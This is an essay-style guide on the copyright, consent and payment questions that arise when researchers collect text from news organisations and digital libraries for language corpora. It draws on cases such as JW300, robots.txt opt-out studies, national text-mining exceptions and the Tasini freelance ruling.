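# Consent and Fair Payment When Collecting Text from News Organisations and Digital Libraries for Language Research

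## What is being collected and who has a stake in it

A corpus is a collection of texts that researchers gather for computers to analyse or learn from. Linguists built the first corpora to study how people write and speak, and *Corpus Linguistics and Ethics* (Brookes and McEnery) describes corpora as large, representative bodies of naturally occurring language. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language, use corpora mainly to train language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. They also use corpora to make test material. For *Kencorpus*, Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues (2022) gathered 5.6 million words of Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya text in Kenya, then wrote 7,537 question-and-answer pairs about the Swahili part, which other teams can use to measure how well a program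 reads Swahili.

Somebody wrote each of those texts, and somebody, often not the writer, may own the copyright. A research team can ask for permission, pay, rely on an exception in copyright law, or copy what it finds. Teams often report this in only a sentence or two of the published paper, for example that the staff of a news site agreed to help and received a small "token" of thanks, and that the team followed the relevant privacy policies. How much such a statement establishes depends on what the team collected and who had a say in its use.

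### Why news and books

The web has more English text than a team can use, but it has little in most other languages, and much of that comes from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025), a very large multilingual web corpus, covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Scripture is a poor sample of a language. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), which relies mostly on Bible verses, acknowledges that religious text differs substantially from conversation and news in vocabulary, register and sentence structure.

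Web text may not be in the language it is labelled as. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish portion of mC4, a standard web corpus, and could trace only 42.2% of its documents to known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% looked like machine translation and 21.9% were in Hebrew. Their replacement corpus has 915 million words, 723 million of them from scanned books.

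The balance between books and news varies with the language. Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, counted roughly 7 million words of text in Hausa, which has 80 to 100 million speakers. News and international broadcasters supplied about 2 million of those words. For Fongbe, a national language of Benin, they found about 170,000 words and no news. Most of the Fongbe text comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, whose terms of use forbid machine learning. The training text for isiZulu and isiXhosa in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) combines web pages with articles from the newspaper *Isolezwe*.

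### Two routes to the text

On the first route, someone inside a news organisation exports its archive and hands over the files. Wanjawa and colleagues collected some of their text this way. Kenyan media houses that broadcast in Dholuo and Luhya gave them news transcripts as computer files, and publishers supplied either files or printed pages for photocopying. The project had agreements with several of these institutions. An export gives researchers cleaner text than they could scrape from web pages, and someone to ask about it. That person may know how to run the export but lack the authority to approve it.

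On the second route, researchers download from a digital library and may never speak to anyone there. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes using this route to gather text for a Tamil language model. The team's first pool held 37.4 billion text tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 98% came from the web and only 0.48 billion from modern literary books. The team took scanned books from a state digital library and from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that lets the public upload and download material. Many of the scans were only images of pages, so the team used optical character recognition software to turn them into text. By mid-June 2026, the team had converted 625,048 pages.

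Many projects mix news and books. Yadav, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *MaiBERT*, assembled about 18 million words of Maithili, a language of Nepal and India. Of these, 10.4 million came from 418 scanned documents, 6.6 million from news sites and most of the rest from Wikipedia. A team can also ask a library for its books. Katz and colleagues used books from the Yiddish Book Center's digital library under a research agreement with the center.

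### An invented example

The following case is invented, though it resembles the Maithili corpus in kind and is about three times as large.

A research team receives 40,000 articles, totalling 16 million words, from a news site. The site's employees wrote 34,000 of them, and freelancers wrote the other 6,000. Two staff members spend a combined 30 hours exporting the articles, and the team gives each of them $50.

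The team then adds 600 books from the Internet Archive, which contain another 36 million words. 350 of the books are old enough to be in the public domain, so copyright no longer protects them. The people who uploaded the scans gave another 150 a Creative Commons label, which marks a standard public licence for reuse. The last 100 have no rights information.

In its draft paper the team states that staff consented, that they received a token incentive and that it followed privacy policies.

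### Who can claim what

In many countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their job, whereas freelancers keep theirs unless a contract transfers it. The news site is therefore probably the rights holder for the 34,000 articles, but may not be for the 6,000. Writers can object even to the reuse of work they gave away. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) examines BookCorpus, a collection of books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. The writers had put their books online free of charge but had not consented to their inclusion in the corpus, and many of the books carried notices against redistribution.

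Publishers have a commercial interest as well as a copyright. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, report that when data scientists asked South Africa's public broadcaster for text and speech in local languages, it replied that licensing had to come first because others could commercialise models trained on the material. Publishers have since grown warier. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that news sites used to tolerate copying because it brought them acknowledgement and readers, and that AI companies have broken this exchange. Publishers now respond with lawsuits, licences and blocks, which also stop researchers who had no part in the dispute.

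The people mentioned in the articles own none of the text, yet they may have the most to lose from its collection. Someone who appeared in a court report fifteen years ago has an interest in privacy and, in many countries, legal rights over personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles. The researchers sought no consent from the people in the coverage, on the ground that they are subjects of published journalism. That is a good reason to publish the articles without consent, since journalism could hardly exist if every subject had a veto, but a weaker reason to collect them. The researchers partly concede this, accepting that gathering public articles on such a scale changes what people can practically find, and they restrict access for that reason.

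A library or platform that hosts text often does not own the copyright, but it controls access and can set conditions for anyone who uses the site. When the host is also the rights holder, as with the Jehovah's Witnesses, a refusal is hard to get around. Researchers had compiled JW300 from the organisation's religious texts in more than 300 languages, and African NLP teams had come to depend on it. The organisation had it withdrawn, which Okorie and Marivate consider a major setback for work on African languages.

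News sites often store readers' comments alongside the articles, so an export can include them. Commenters wrote those words, usually without imagining that they might end up in a corpus. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), which covers nearly three decades of Italian discussion boards, treats privacy and consent as concerns even though anyone could read the posts, and it anonymises all the usernames. Katz and colleagues went further with two Yiddish forums. They deleted usernames, timestamps, signatures and the links between replies, then cut up the remaining text and shuffled it so that nobody could reassemble a user's history.

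The language community's claim is the hardest to pin down, because it belongs to a group and copyright law mostly deals with individual owners. *MUDIDI* (2026), a study of how to digitise dictionaries, recommends that work on Indigenous languages follow the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). In practice this means getting consent before using the data, crediting the community, and returning part of the corpus's value to it, which is known as benefit sharing. Okorie and Marivate show what can happen otherwise. Volunteers in East Africa gave voice recordings to a project free of charge, and the project released them under a licence that allows commercial use, so a company may sell the resulting products back to the same communities. It is much less clear who could consent on a community's behalf. A small Indigenous nation may have a council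 with that authority, but there is no such body for a language with ten million speakers in three countries.

Each party can consent only to the use of what it controls. In the invented case, the two staff members can agree to do the export and can fairly expect to be paid for their time. The news site can license its employees' articles, but it can license a freelancer's article only if it holds the necessary rights, and it cannot waive the privacy of the people in any of them. An uploader's Creative Commons label is valid only if the uploader owned the copyright, which someone who scans another person's book usually does not. The 350 old books have no remaining copyright owner to ask, but they may contain material that a community regards as restricted. A single item can also be subject to more than one claim. In Okorie and Marivate's example of a database of donated voices, copyright may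 protect the database as a whole, while each recording is personal information about the donor.

### What makes an agreement consent

Permission and consent are easy to confuse. Permission to copy and use a text comes from a rights holder, while consent comes from a person whom the research affects. According to Brookes and McEnery, researchers do not usually need informed consent for novels, newspapers and other writing meant for the public, though they may need the copyright holder's permission. The writer's consent does matter for private letters and student essays. So when the invented team writes that "staff consented", it uses a term from research on human participants for what is, at least for the articles, chiefly a copyright question.

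Where consent is the right word, the person giving it must have enough information. Brookes and McEnery hold that participants cannot give informed consent unless they know of any plan to distribute the corpus. The consent forms in the Kenyan project explained its aims and how the team would process, share and use the data, and everyone who signed kept a copy.

The person must also be free to refuse, and a signature does not guarantee that. In Kenya, school managers signed for groups of pupils, and the team took contributions only from pupils who were willing, but a pupil may find it hard to say no to a head teacher. An employee whose editor asks for help with an export may have the same difficulty.

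Someone can be well informed and glad to help but still have no right to hand the material over. To account for this, Wanjawa and colleagues used a form accompanying each text to ask for confirmation that the copyright owner had given the right to reproduce the work.

The next condition is scope, meaning which texts the agreement covers and for what uses. A reporter who agrees to a study of grammar has not agreed to the training of a commercial chatbot. Uses tend to expand because a corpus outlives the project that made it, and Brookes and McEnery warn that later users may use it for purposes its builders never imagined or would not have approved. The last condition is the ability to withdraw. Removing one person's text can be impossible once other people have copies, so an honest consent form gives the date after which withdrawal will no longer work.

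*Addressing "Documentation Debt"* proposes a similar test for BookCorpus, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The list omits authority, presumably because the test was designed for authors, who can consent for their own books. For a news archive, authority may be the condition most likely to fail. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte training corpus, counts consent as absent wherever it is ambiguous or unknown. It applies this rule even to the Enron emails, a set of company messages that researchers have shared freely for years, because the people in them never had a chance to agree.

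### Four documents that people confuse

A team that wants to show it acted properly can point to several kinds of document, each from a different body and about a different question.

| Document | Who issues it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | The rights holder | Copying, adapting and sharing the text | The privacy of people in the text |
| Terms of use | The website or library | What visitors may do on the site, including automated copying | Whether the host owns the text |
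| Privacy policy | The website or library | How the site handles personal data, chiefly that of its own users | Whether anyone may copy the articles |
| Research-ethics approval | A university or other ethics board | The treatment of people who take part in research | Copyright and the site's terms |

One corpus may need several kinds of permission. Katz and colleagues had an agreement for the books, relied on open licences for Wikipedia, obtained approval for non-commercial research from one magazine, and used a newspaper's archive under a provision in its terms of use. They had no such permission for the forums and other web pages, so they relied on fair use, an exception in copyright law. Complying with a site's terms does not show that the writers agreed. *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion text tokens, includes Reddit posts that its makers obtained through an official channel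 and in line with the site's terms, without contacting the people who posted them.

Ethics approval and copyright are also separate issues. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested how well language models follow whole novels, and the ethics board at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. The annotators consented to publication of their work and received the rates they preferred. The team bought every copyrighted book it used but still withheld the copyrighted part of the data.

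In its draft, the invented team mentions only one of the four documents, the privacy policy, in which a site mainly explains how it treats its own users' data. The team does not mention a licence for the 40,000 articles, the Internet Archive's terms of use or an ethics review.

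## Deciding whether permission is needed

The invented team may not be at fault for not mentioning a licence, because several countries let researchers copy text for analysis without asking the owner. The conditions vary a good deal, and a team that relies on one of these exceptions should be able to say which one.

### What the law allows

Copyright matters because text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, begins with copying. A team downloads, cleans and stores articles, then feeds them to a program. Each copy needs a licence or a copyright exception unless the text is in the public domain.

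In *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022) chose public-domain text, collecting 2.8 million articles in 44 languages from Voice of America, whose output has no copyright under US federal law because government employees produce it. They still had to filter out stories by the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, which stay in copyright wherever they appear. A local news site that runs agency stories also has text in its archive whose copyright belongs to the agencies.

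For text still in copyright, the main rules are these.

| Rule | Who may copy | For what purpose | What a refusal by the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions with lawful access | Scientific research | Nothing; contract terms against mining have no force |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Any | An express opt-out removes the exception |
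| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research | Nothing; contract terms against mining have no force |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Uses that do not aim at enjoying the work | No opt-out, but the exception ends where the use would unreasonably harm the owner |
| US, fair use | Anyone | No fixed list; courts weigh each case | Does not settle the matter, though a site's terms may bind its users |

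Both European rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A university normally counts as a research organisation, but a commercial company does not. An institute does not count either if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

"Lawful access" is the condition most likely to cause trouble. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, it covers anything that is free to read online, and a publisher cannot use contract terms to rule out mining for research. A publisher can still refuse to sell a subscription, however, and Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* that the lawful access requirement can restrict research or even make the exception unusable.

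If the two staff members in the invented case had no authority to release the archive, the team may not have lawful access to the exported files, even though it could lawfully have copied the same articles from the public site.

In Article 3, the European Union allows "reproductions and extractions" and lets researchers keep the copies if they store them securely, but it does not give anyone the right to publish the corpus.

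Article 4 is open to companies too, but rights holders can opt out of it. Margoni and Kretschmer point to this difference in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* when they call Article 3 alone "imperative", meaning that private agreements cannot override it. Rights holders usually opt out with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. The case study *Masakhane* reports that German courts have also accepted an explicit reservation of rights in a site's terms, though how far a reservation must be machine-readable is not settled across the EU.

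In Britain, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copying for computational analysis when the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Passing the copy to someone else without the owner's permission is an infringement, so a British team could build and study the invented corpus but would need permission to send it to colleagues at another university.

Japan is more permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows both companies and universities to use a work without permission if their purpose is not to "enjoy" it, which roughly means reading it for what it expresses. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, relied on this provision to collect 173 million web pages.

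To decide whether copying is fair use, US courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. This makes the doctrine flexible and hard to predict.

Many countries give researchers less legal protection. Teresa Hackett, writing for the library organisation EIFL, notes that Kenya's exception is narrower than fair use and that Ghana has no equivalent. Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, argues that public research institutions in South Africa and Nigeria need no licence to train language models on public broadcasters' material. This is a scholar's reading of the statutes, and a team that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. When a project has members in several countries, an exception that protects one member may not cover the others.

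### Where the courts stand

Legislators wrote the British, European and Japanese exceptions before chatbots became popular, and courts are still working out whether mining includes training one.

The main European case is *Like Company v Google Ireland*, which a Hungarian press publisher brought over Google's chatbot. A Hungarian court referred it to the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025. According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, the judges must decide whether training a language model and generating text with it count as copying or communication to the public. They must also interpret the Article 4 exception.

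The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, expected the Advocate General's opinion on 3 September, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the delivery date as 3 November. The opinion is advisory, and the judges have not yet ruled.

The EU's political institutions are also divided. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology thinks the mining exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers buy licences. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urge the Court to be cautious. University researchers could benefit from that caution because Articles 3 and 4 share one definition of text and data mining. If the Court decides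 that training a generative model falls outside that definition, Article 3 may not cover it either.

Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that two lower courts in the United States had accepted fair use as a defence for AI training by July 2025. Both cases were about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm could often win. News publishers may have such evidence, since a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to the article. In April 2025, a judge let the main copyright claims in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI go ahead.

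Rights groups also pursue people who only host a corpus. The Star's *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (2024) reports that the person offering a Dutch corpus accepted a cease-and-desist order and took the corpus down. The group's director said it was unclear whether AI companies had already used it. Small research projects have reason to be concerned too. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) scored 249 African language projects for legal risk and placed most in the medium-to-high range.

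### JW300

The best-documented refusal in language research concerns JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that African translation researchers had come to rely on. Agić and Vulić (2019) built it from the organisation's website, jw.org, mainly using the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The organisation publishes the same articles in hundreds of languages, so sentences can be matched across languages to produce paired examples from which a program learns to translate.

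According to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), JW300 contained 109 million sentences in 343 languages. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) counts 101 African languages among them. For many of these languages, no other source was comparable. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) drew 459,871 sentence pairs from JW300, about fifteen times the 30,760 it drew from the Bible. Okorie recounts that Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, used JW300 to build 45 models that translate from English into 32 African languages. The network's researchers took test sentences from JW300 as well as training data.

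The licence for the JW300 corpus was vague from the start. Agić and Vulić's conference poster gave it as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", roughly a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, which only the copyright owner could grant. Two years later, *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* described the corpus as free for all non-commercial use, without the qualification. Researchers could download it from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. OPUS's stated policy is to offer only files its maintainers believe they may redistribute, and to remove files after a legitimate complaint.

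As the work grew, Masakhane asked CIPIT, a Nairobi centre for intellectual property law, whether its use of the corpus was legal. According to Hackett, CIPIT found a copyright notice on the website that expressly ruled out text and data mining, and asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf. The organisation declined. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, said the answer was "a blatant no" even after a demonstration of how much good the work had done.

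Jehovah's Witnesses' *Questions From Readers* explains that the organisation generally guards its texts because opponents had reposted them to draw in members and sow doubt, and others had used them in advertisements and on goods for sale. Translation research does neither, but a publisher with those worries has little to gain by making exceptions.

Published accounts disagree about the dates. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) and *Masakhane* both date the legal advice to 2023. But Palen-Michel and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that JW300 was already unavailable, because its distributors had lacked the copyright holders' permission. The accounts conflict much less if the end of the public download and Masakhane's legal review were separate events.

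The download ended first, some time before June 2022. It was probably still available for much of 2021, since *AfroMT* (September 2021) gives OPUS as its source. *MMTAfrica* (April 2022) still used JW300, perhaps from an older copy. Researchers discussed the case at a conference in South Africa on 23–27 January 2023, so the legal advice, and very likely the refusal, must date from that month at the latest and more plausibly from 2022. The later accounts seem to give the year the case became public instead.

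Masakhane stopped using the corpus. Hackett reports that its models still exist, while *Masakhane* reports that the project halted translation work and could not deploy or share models trained on the data. Both accounts may be true, because the models can exist even if no one is free to release them.

Replacements were small. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022) found public translated news text for only five African languages, with 5,898 sentences for Hausa. Voice of America's articles are more plentiful, but most have no matched translation, so they cannot replace translated text.

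In late 2024, a copy of JW300 was still available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and had been downloaded 1,266 times in the previous month. Hutchinson also cites an audit that found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 languages in a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, a 2023 web corpus. People who never asked for permission could therefore keep using the text, while Masakhane had to stop after asking.

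### Refusal by robots.txt

Few site owners receive a request like Masakhane's. Most who object do so in advance, through robots.txt or their terms of use. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this had become by examining some 14,000 web domains used in three large training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 3,950 were chosen because they supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three.

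For each domain, the team used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of past web pages, to retrieve monthly snapshots of robots.txt and the terms of use from January 2016 to April 2024. It checked which rules applied to the crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) of five AI developers and two non-profit archives, and sorted the terms of use with an automatic classifier. It then weighted the results by the number of text tokens each domain supplied.

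In mid-2023, domains supplying about 1% of the text used robots.txt to fully bar at least one of these crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of use were stricter than robots.txt, and restricted crawling or AI use in some way for 45% of C4.

These figures count a domain as restricted even if it blocked only one crawler, most often OpenAI's. Among the largest C4 domains, sites holding 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI, but sites holding only 13.3% barred Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive many researchers use. Much of the rise therefore came from sites refusing particular companies. A site's robots.txt also often conflicted with its terms, and the owner of a site that blocks one named crawler may never have considered access by a university.

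*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that nearly 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler by May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023. About 9% of misinformation sites did so. Respecting every block may therefore remove a larger share of reliable reporting than of misinformation from a corpus.

Researchers can also miss a refusal because they never visit the site. In *FUNDUS*, Dallabetta, Dobberstein and colleagues (2024) present a tool that collects articles from 39 publishers. They say a crawler should be "polite", taking text only from newspapers that permit it. The tool can also extract articles from Common Crawl's stored news pages, which go back to 2016. A page saved in 2018 does not show an objection the publisher added in 2024, so a team working from stored copies has to check the live site separately.

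### What it costs to respect a refusal

The case for overriding refusals would be stronger if a good model could not be trained without the refused text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Excluding the text made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

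A Norwegian experiment had a different result. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) compared models trained with and without publishers' material. Adding newspapers and books tended to improve performance on a varied set of Norwegian tasks, although fiction seemed to make it worse.

The two results are compatible. In English, a fact missing from one newspaper probably appears on many other sites. Norwegian has fewer substitutes, and Yorùbá has fewer still, as the loss of JW300 showed. Researchers therefore lose more by respecting a refusal when a language has less text, and they most often approach news sites and archives for text in small languages. Neither experiment measured the loss of recent events or local knowledge, for which a news archive is hardest to replace.

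A team can sometimes avoid a restricted source without ending up with a worse model. Okazaki and colleagues decided against building on ClueWeb22, a large web corpus, because they could not have released the resulting model under an open licence. In their comparison, ClueWeb22 raised one model's average score on Japanese tests by 5.0 points, while their own corpus raised it by 7.0. However, the gain partly reflects the considerable effort they put into cleaning Japanese text, and they had 63 billion web pages to select from, which few teams have.

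### Does a lawful use still need a yes?

Okazaki and colleagues cite Article 30-4 in their ethics statement as the justification for building their corpus and models. That may well be enough legally. But a statute reflects how a legislature weighed the interests of publishers, companies and the public, and it does not oblige anyone to do everything it permits. An EU university could probably have mined jw.org under Article 3 despite the site's terms, but whether it should do so after being refused permission is a separate question.

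One argument for asking permission is that authors, such as those whose books are in BookCorpus, should have some control over their work. This argument is weaker for news, because the publisher usually decides and can sell or refuse a licence against its reporters' wishes.

Changed expectations are a better reason to ask permission. A news publisher that put an article online in 2012 could expect readers, search engines and perhaps a few linguists to use it. It could not refuse a use it had never heard of, so the lack of a refusal is little evidence of consent. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent. Publishers changed their robots.txt files quickly once they knew about AI crawlers, which suggests that many would have objected sooner if they had known.

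The decision also depends on whether the use could reduce the publisher's income. A chatbot that summarises the day's news might draw readers away from a newspaper, but a count of verb forms would not. Most research corpora fall somewhere in between, and their builders often cannot tell where, because anyone who downloads a public corpus can train a commercial product on it. A free copy also competes with any licence the publisher hopes to sell. These concerns apply much more to recent articles and public release than to a private study of old articles.

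One argument against requiring permission is that nobody owns the grammar of Swahili or the facts in a news report. Another is that research on powerful institutions would suffer if they could choose who studied them. For example, EFF, a digital rights group, represents a member of the Jehovah's Witnesses who built tools to analyse how the organisation's public statements had changed over time, along with an archive that included documents it had suppressed. Such a project would not survive if it needed the organisation's permission. EFF accuses the Watch Tower Society, the organisation's publishing body, of using weak copyright claims to unmask anonymous critics.

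The argument is less persuasive when the planned output is a general-purpose model. Hutchinson observes that the easiest benefits to identify are those researchers receive themselves, such as citations and career progress. Masakhane could point to benefits beyond these, since its models served languages that commercial systems had neglected.

Requiring permission also gives owners a veto, which can harm people who had no part in the decision. Speakers of 101 African languages lost a resource because of a decision by a US-based organisation. Owners who agree may still set conditions that defeat the researchers' purpose. South Africa's public broadcaster eventually offered researchers at the University of Pretoria a free licence, but Okorie reports that it wanted to own any resulting translations and annotated datasets, which the researchers had planned to release for others to use. A former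 board member attributed the broadcaster's caution to its finances, as about 80% of its revenue was commercial and 3% came from the state.

Asking permission also favours publishers that can answer. A national newspaper may have a licensing department, but a local paper that closed in 2009 has nobody to reply. PIJIP, a programme on intellectual property at American University, notes that rights owners sometimes refuse to allow mining or do not respond. If researchers leave out everyone who fails to reply, the corpus will over-represent publishers with staff to handle requests. This is a real drawback, though researchers can at least measure the gap and report it.

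On balance, a refusal deserves more weight than silence. If an owner has considered this kind of use and refused it, researchers should normally leave the text out, even if a legal exception would let them copy it. Research into the owner itself is different, because owners should not be able to block criticism of themselves. If an owner cannot be found or does not reply, the objections to treating silence as a veto are strong and the evidence of harm is weak, so a team with a legal exception can reasonably go ahead if it keeps the text private. A team training a generative model for public release should try harder to get an answer, because publishers have been objecting to that use since 2023.

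### A decision procedure

1. Divide the text by owner. In the invented case this separates the employees' articles from the freelancers' and from any agency stories, and sets aside the 350 public-domain books.

2. Write down which country the copying will happen in, who will do it, and what will happen to the corpus afterwards. Then name the exception that covers those facts. If a company is funding the work or will receive the data, get legal advice before relying on a research exception.

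3. Check how the team gets access. Reading a public page is usually lawful. An internal export needs approval from someone with the authority to release it, so the invented team has to go back to the news site's management whatever the copyright exception allows.

4. Look for an existing refusal in robots.txt, the terms of use and the copyright notice, and save a dated copy of each. Read what it covers. A block on one company's crawler is weaker evidence than a sentence forbidding all text and data mining.

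5. Ask the owner if the team wants to publish the text, train a generative model for release, or use material that is not already public. The research exceptions in the EU and the UK do not cover publishing the text, so for that purpose the team needs a licence. Ask as well when the owner is small and easy to reach, since one email costs little and a local paper may know things about its archive that the team does not.

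6. If the answer is no, leave the text out, unless the research examines the owner and a lawyer confirms that an exception applies. If there is no answer after a reminder, use the text only under a named exception, keep it private, and record the attempts.

7. Repeat the check for refusals before releasing the corpus or any model trained on it. JW300 was a free download when many teams began their work and had gone by the time some of them finished.

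## Getting permission from a news organisation

A news site usually keeps its archive in a content management system, the software staff use to write, edit and store articles. Dozens of employees may be able to export files from it, but very few have the authority to license them. A research team is likely to meet the people who run the software before it meets anyone who can sign a licence.

### Access and authority

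A chief executive or managing director normally has the authority to license the archive, and at a large publisher may delegate it to a licensing manager or the legal department. A web developer or archivist can access the files for the company's own purposes but has no power to give them away. An editor-in-chief decides what the site publishes and may assume, sometimes wrongly, that this includes deciding who gets the archive. The simplest check is to ask the person to confirm in writing that they can sign licences for the company. If they don't have that authority, they can usually name the person who does.

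English and American courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that an employee had no authority to make, if the company led the other side to believe the employee had that authority. A developer's willingness to run an export gives researchers little reason to believe the developer can grant permission, especially when they know that publishers sell licences.

In *MULTIOPED*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a corpus of opinion journalism from ThePerspective, a website that poses a question on a disputed topic and links to two editorials with opposing answers. They got permission from the right person, the site's chief executive, Daniel Ravner, who let them extract and use its data for academic research. The paper names him and states that purpose, so readers can tell who agreed and to what.

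A chief executive can license only what the company has rights in. The site's own writers produced the 1,397 questions, along with a short abstract and a one-sentence summary of each editorial. The 2,584 full editorials in the corpus came from other outlets, and the paper's ethics statement mentions no permission from them. Liu and colleagues may have had a good fair-use argument for copying the editorials, but Ravner's agreement could not give them permission to do so.

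### What a publisher can license

Articles by employees are the simplest case in countries such as the United States, where the employer normally owns the copyright. In Germany, the employee remains the author and the publisher has only the rights of use it gets through the employment relationship, so researchers may need to check the contract even for staff articles.

Permission is more complicated for freelance articles. The best-known ruling on them is the United States Supreme Court's *New York Times Co., Inc., et al. v. Tasini et al* (2001). Six freelance writers sued over 21 articles published in the *New York Times*, *Newsday* and *Sports Illustrated* between 1990 and 1993. The publishers had licensed the full text of their issues to LEXIS/NEXIS, which sold access to a searchable database, and the *Times* had also licensed its text for CD-ROMs. None of the writers had agreed in their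 contracts to have their articles placed in an electronic database.

Under American law, a newspaper's publisher owns the copyright in the selection and arrangement of an issue's contents, while each freelancer owns the copyright in the article they wrote. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the publisher may reproduce the article only as part of that issue, a revision of it, or a later issue in the same series. The publishers argued that a database was a revision. A trial judge agreed, but an appeal court and then the Supreme Court, by seven votes to two, sided with the writers.

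The Court considered what a database user sees. A search brings up a single article separated from the rest of the issue, whereas microfilm shows the article in its original place on the page. The Court compared the databases to an imaginary library that stores a separate copy of every article and fetches them on request. Such a collection would not be a revised edition of the newspaper.

A corpus is much closer to the file room than to microfilm. The publishers had sent LEXIS/NEXIS each article as a separate coded file, which is roughly how a news site would export its archive to researchers. The Court also found that the publishers had infringed by authorising the copies, and the database companies by making and selling them. A research team that accepts freelance articles from a publisher in good faith could be in the same position as the database companies.

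The ruling leaves some research uses unsettled. The publishers did not argue fair use, so the Court did not consider it, and a team with a research exception may still be able to analyse freelance articles privately. The Court did not order anyone to delete the articles. The publishers had warned that a ruling against them would leave gaps in the historical record, and the Court replied that writers and publishers could agree on terms for continued use. It noted that courts in France, Belgium and the Netherlands had also found that putting freelancers' work online or on CD-ROM infringed their copyright.

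Publishers can avoid the problem by contract. *Freelance journalists want control over AI using their work, survey reveals* (Waugh, 2025) quotes Claire Coleman, who has written for British national newspapers for 20 years, as saying that freelancers get used to signing away their rights in order to be paid. Other contracts are narrower. Under the *2023 MODELCONTRACT* (journalist.be, 2024), a template from the Belgian journalists' association, the two sides agree a separate fee for each form of exploitation. A publisher that used it would have to check whether the annex covers data mining or model training. One archive can easily contain articles by the same writer under several contracts.

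According to a template letter to publishers from the Dutch journalists' union NVJ, *de wettelijke transparantieverplichting jegens freelance journalisten* (2025), 37% of journalists in the Netherlands were freelancers in 2024, as were almost all photojournalists.

Other material in the archive comes from outside the newsroom. A site that subscribes to a news agency normally buys the right to publish its stories, but not to pass them on. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) reports that when Dutch publishers agreed to supply their archives for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, the news agency ANP also joined the initiative. Syndicated columns, which one writer or agency sells to many newspapers, raise the same problem. A team that needs only text should ask for an export without photographs, though the captions may also have come from the agency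 that supplied the pictures. Readers generally keep the copyright in their comments, and the site's terms may not let it license them to others, so the export should omit comments unless the research is about them.

A publisher may no longer hold the rights even to its own employees' work. In *copyright issues*, a message to the Corpora-List mailing list for corpus researchers, Chiarcos (2009) explains that since the 1990s publishers had often transferred the rights in published newspaper articles to specialised redistribution companies. These companies guard copyright closely because they make their money by selling it.

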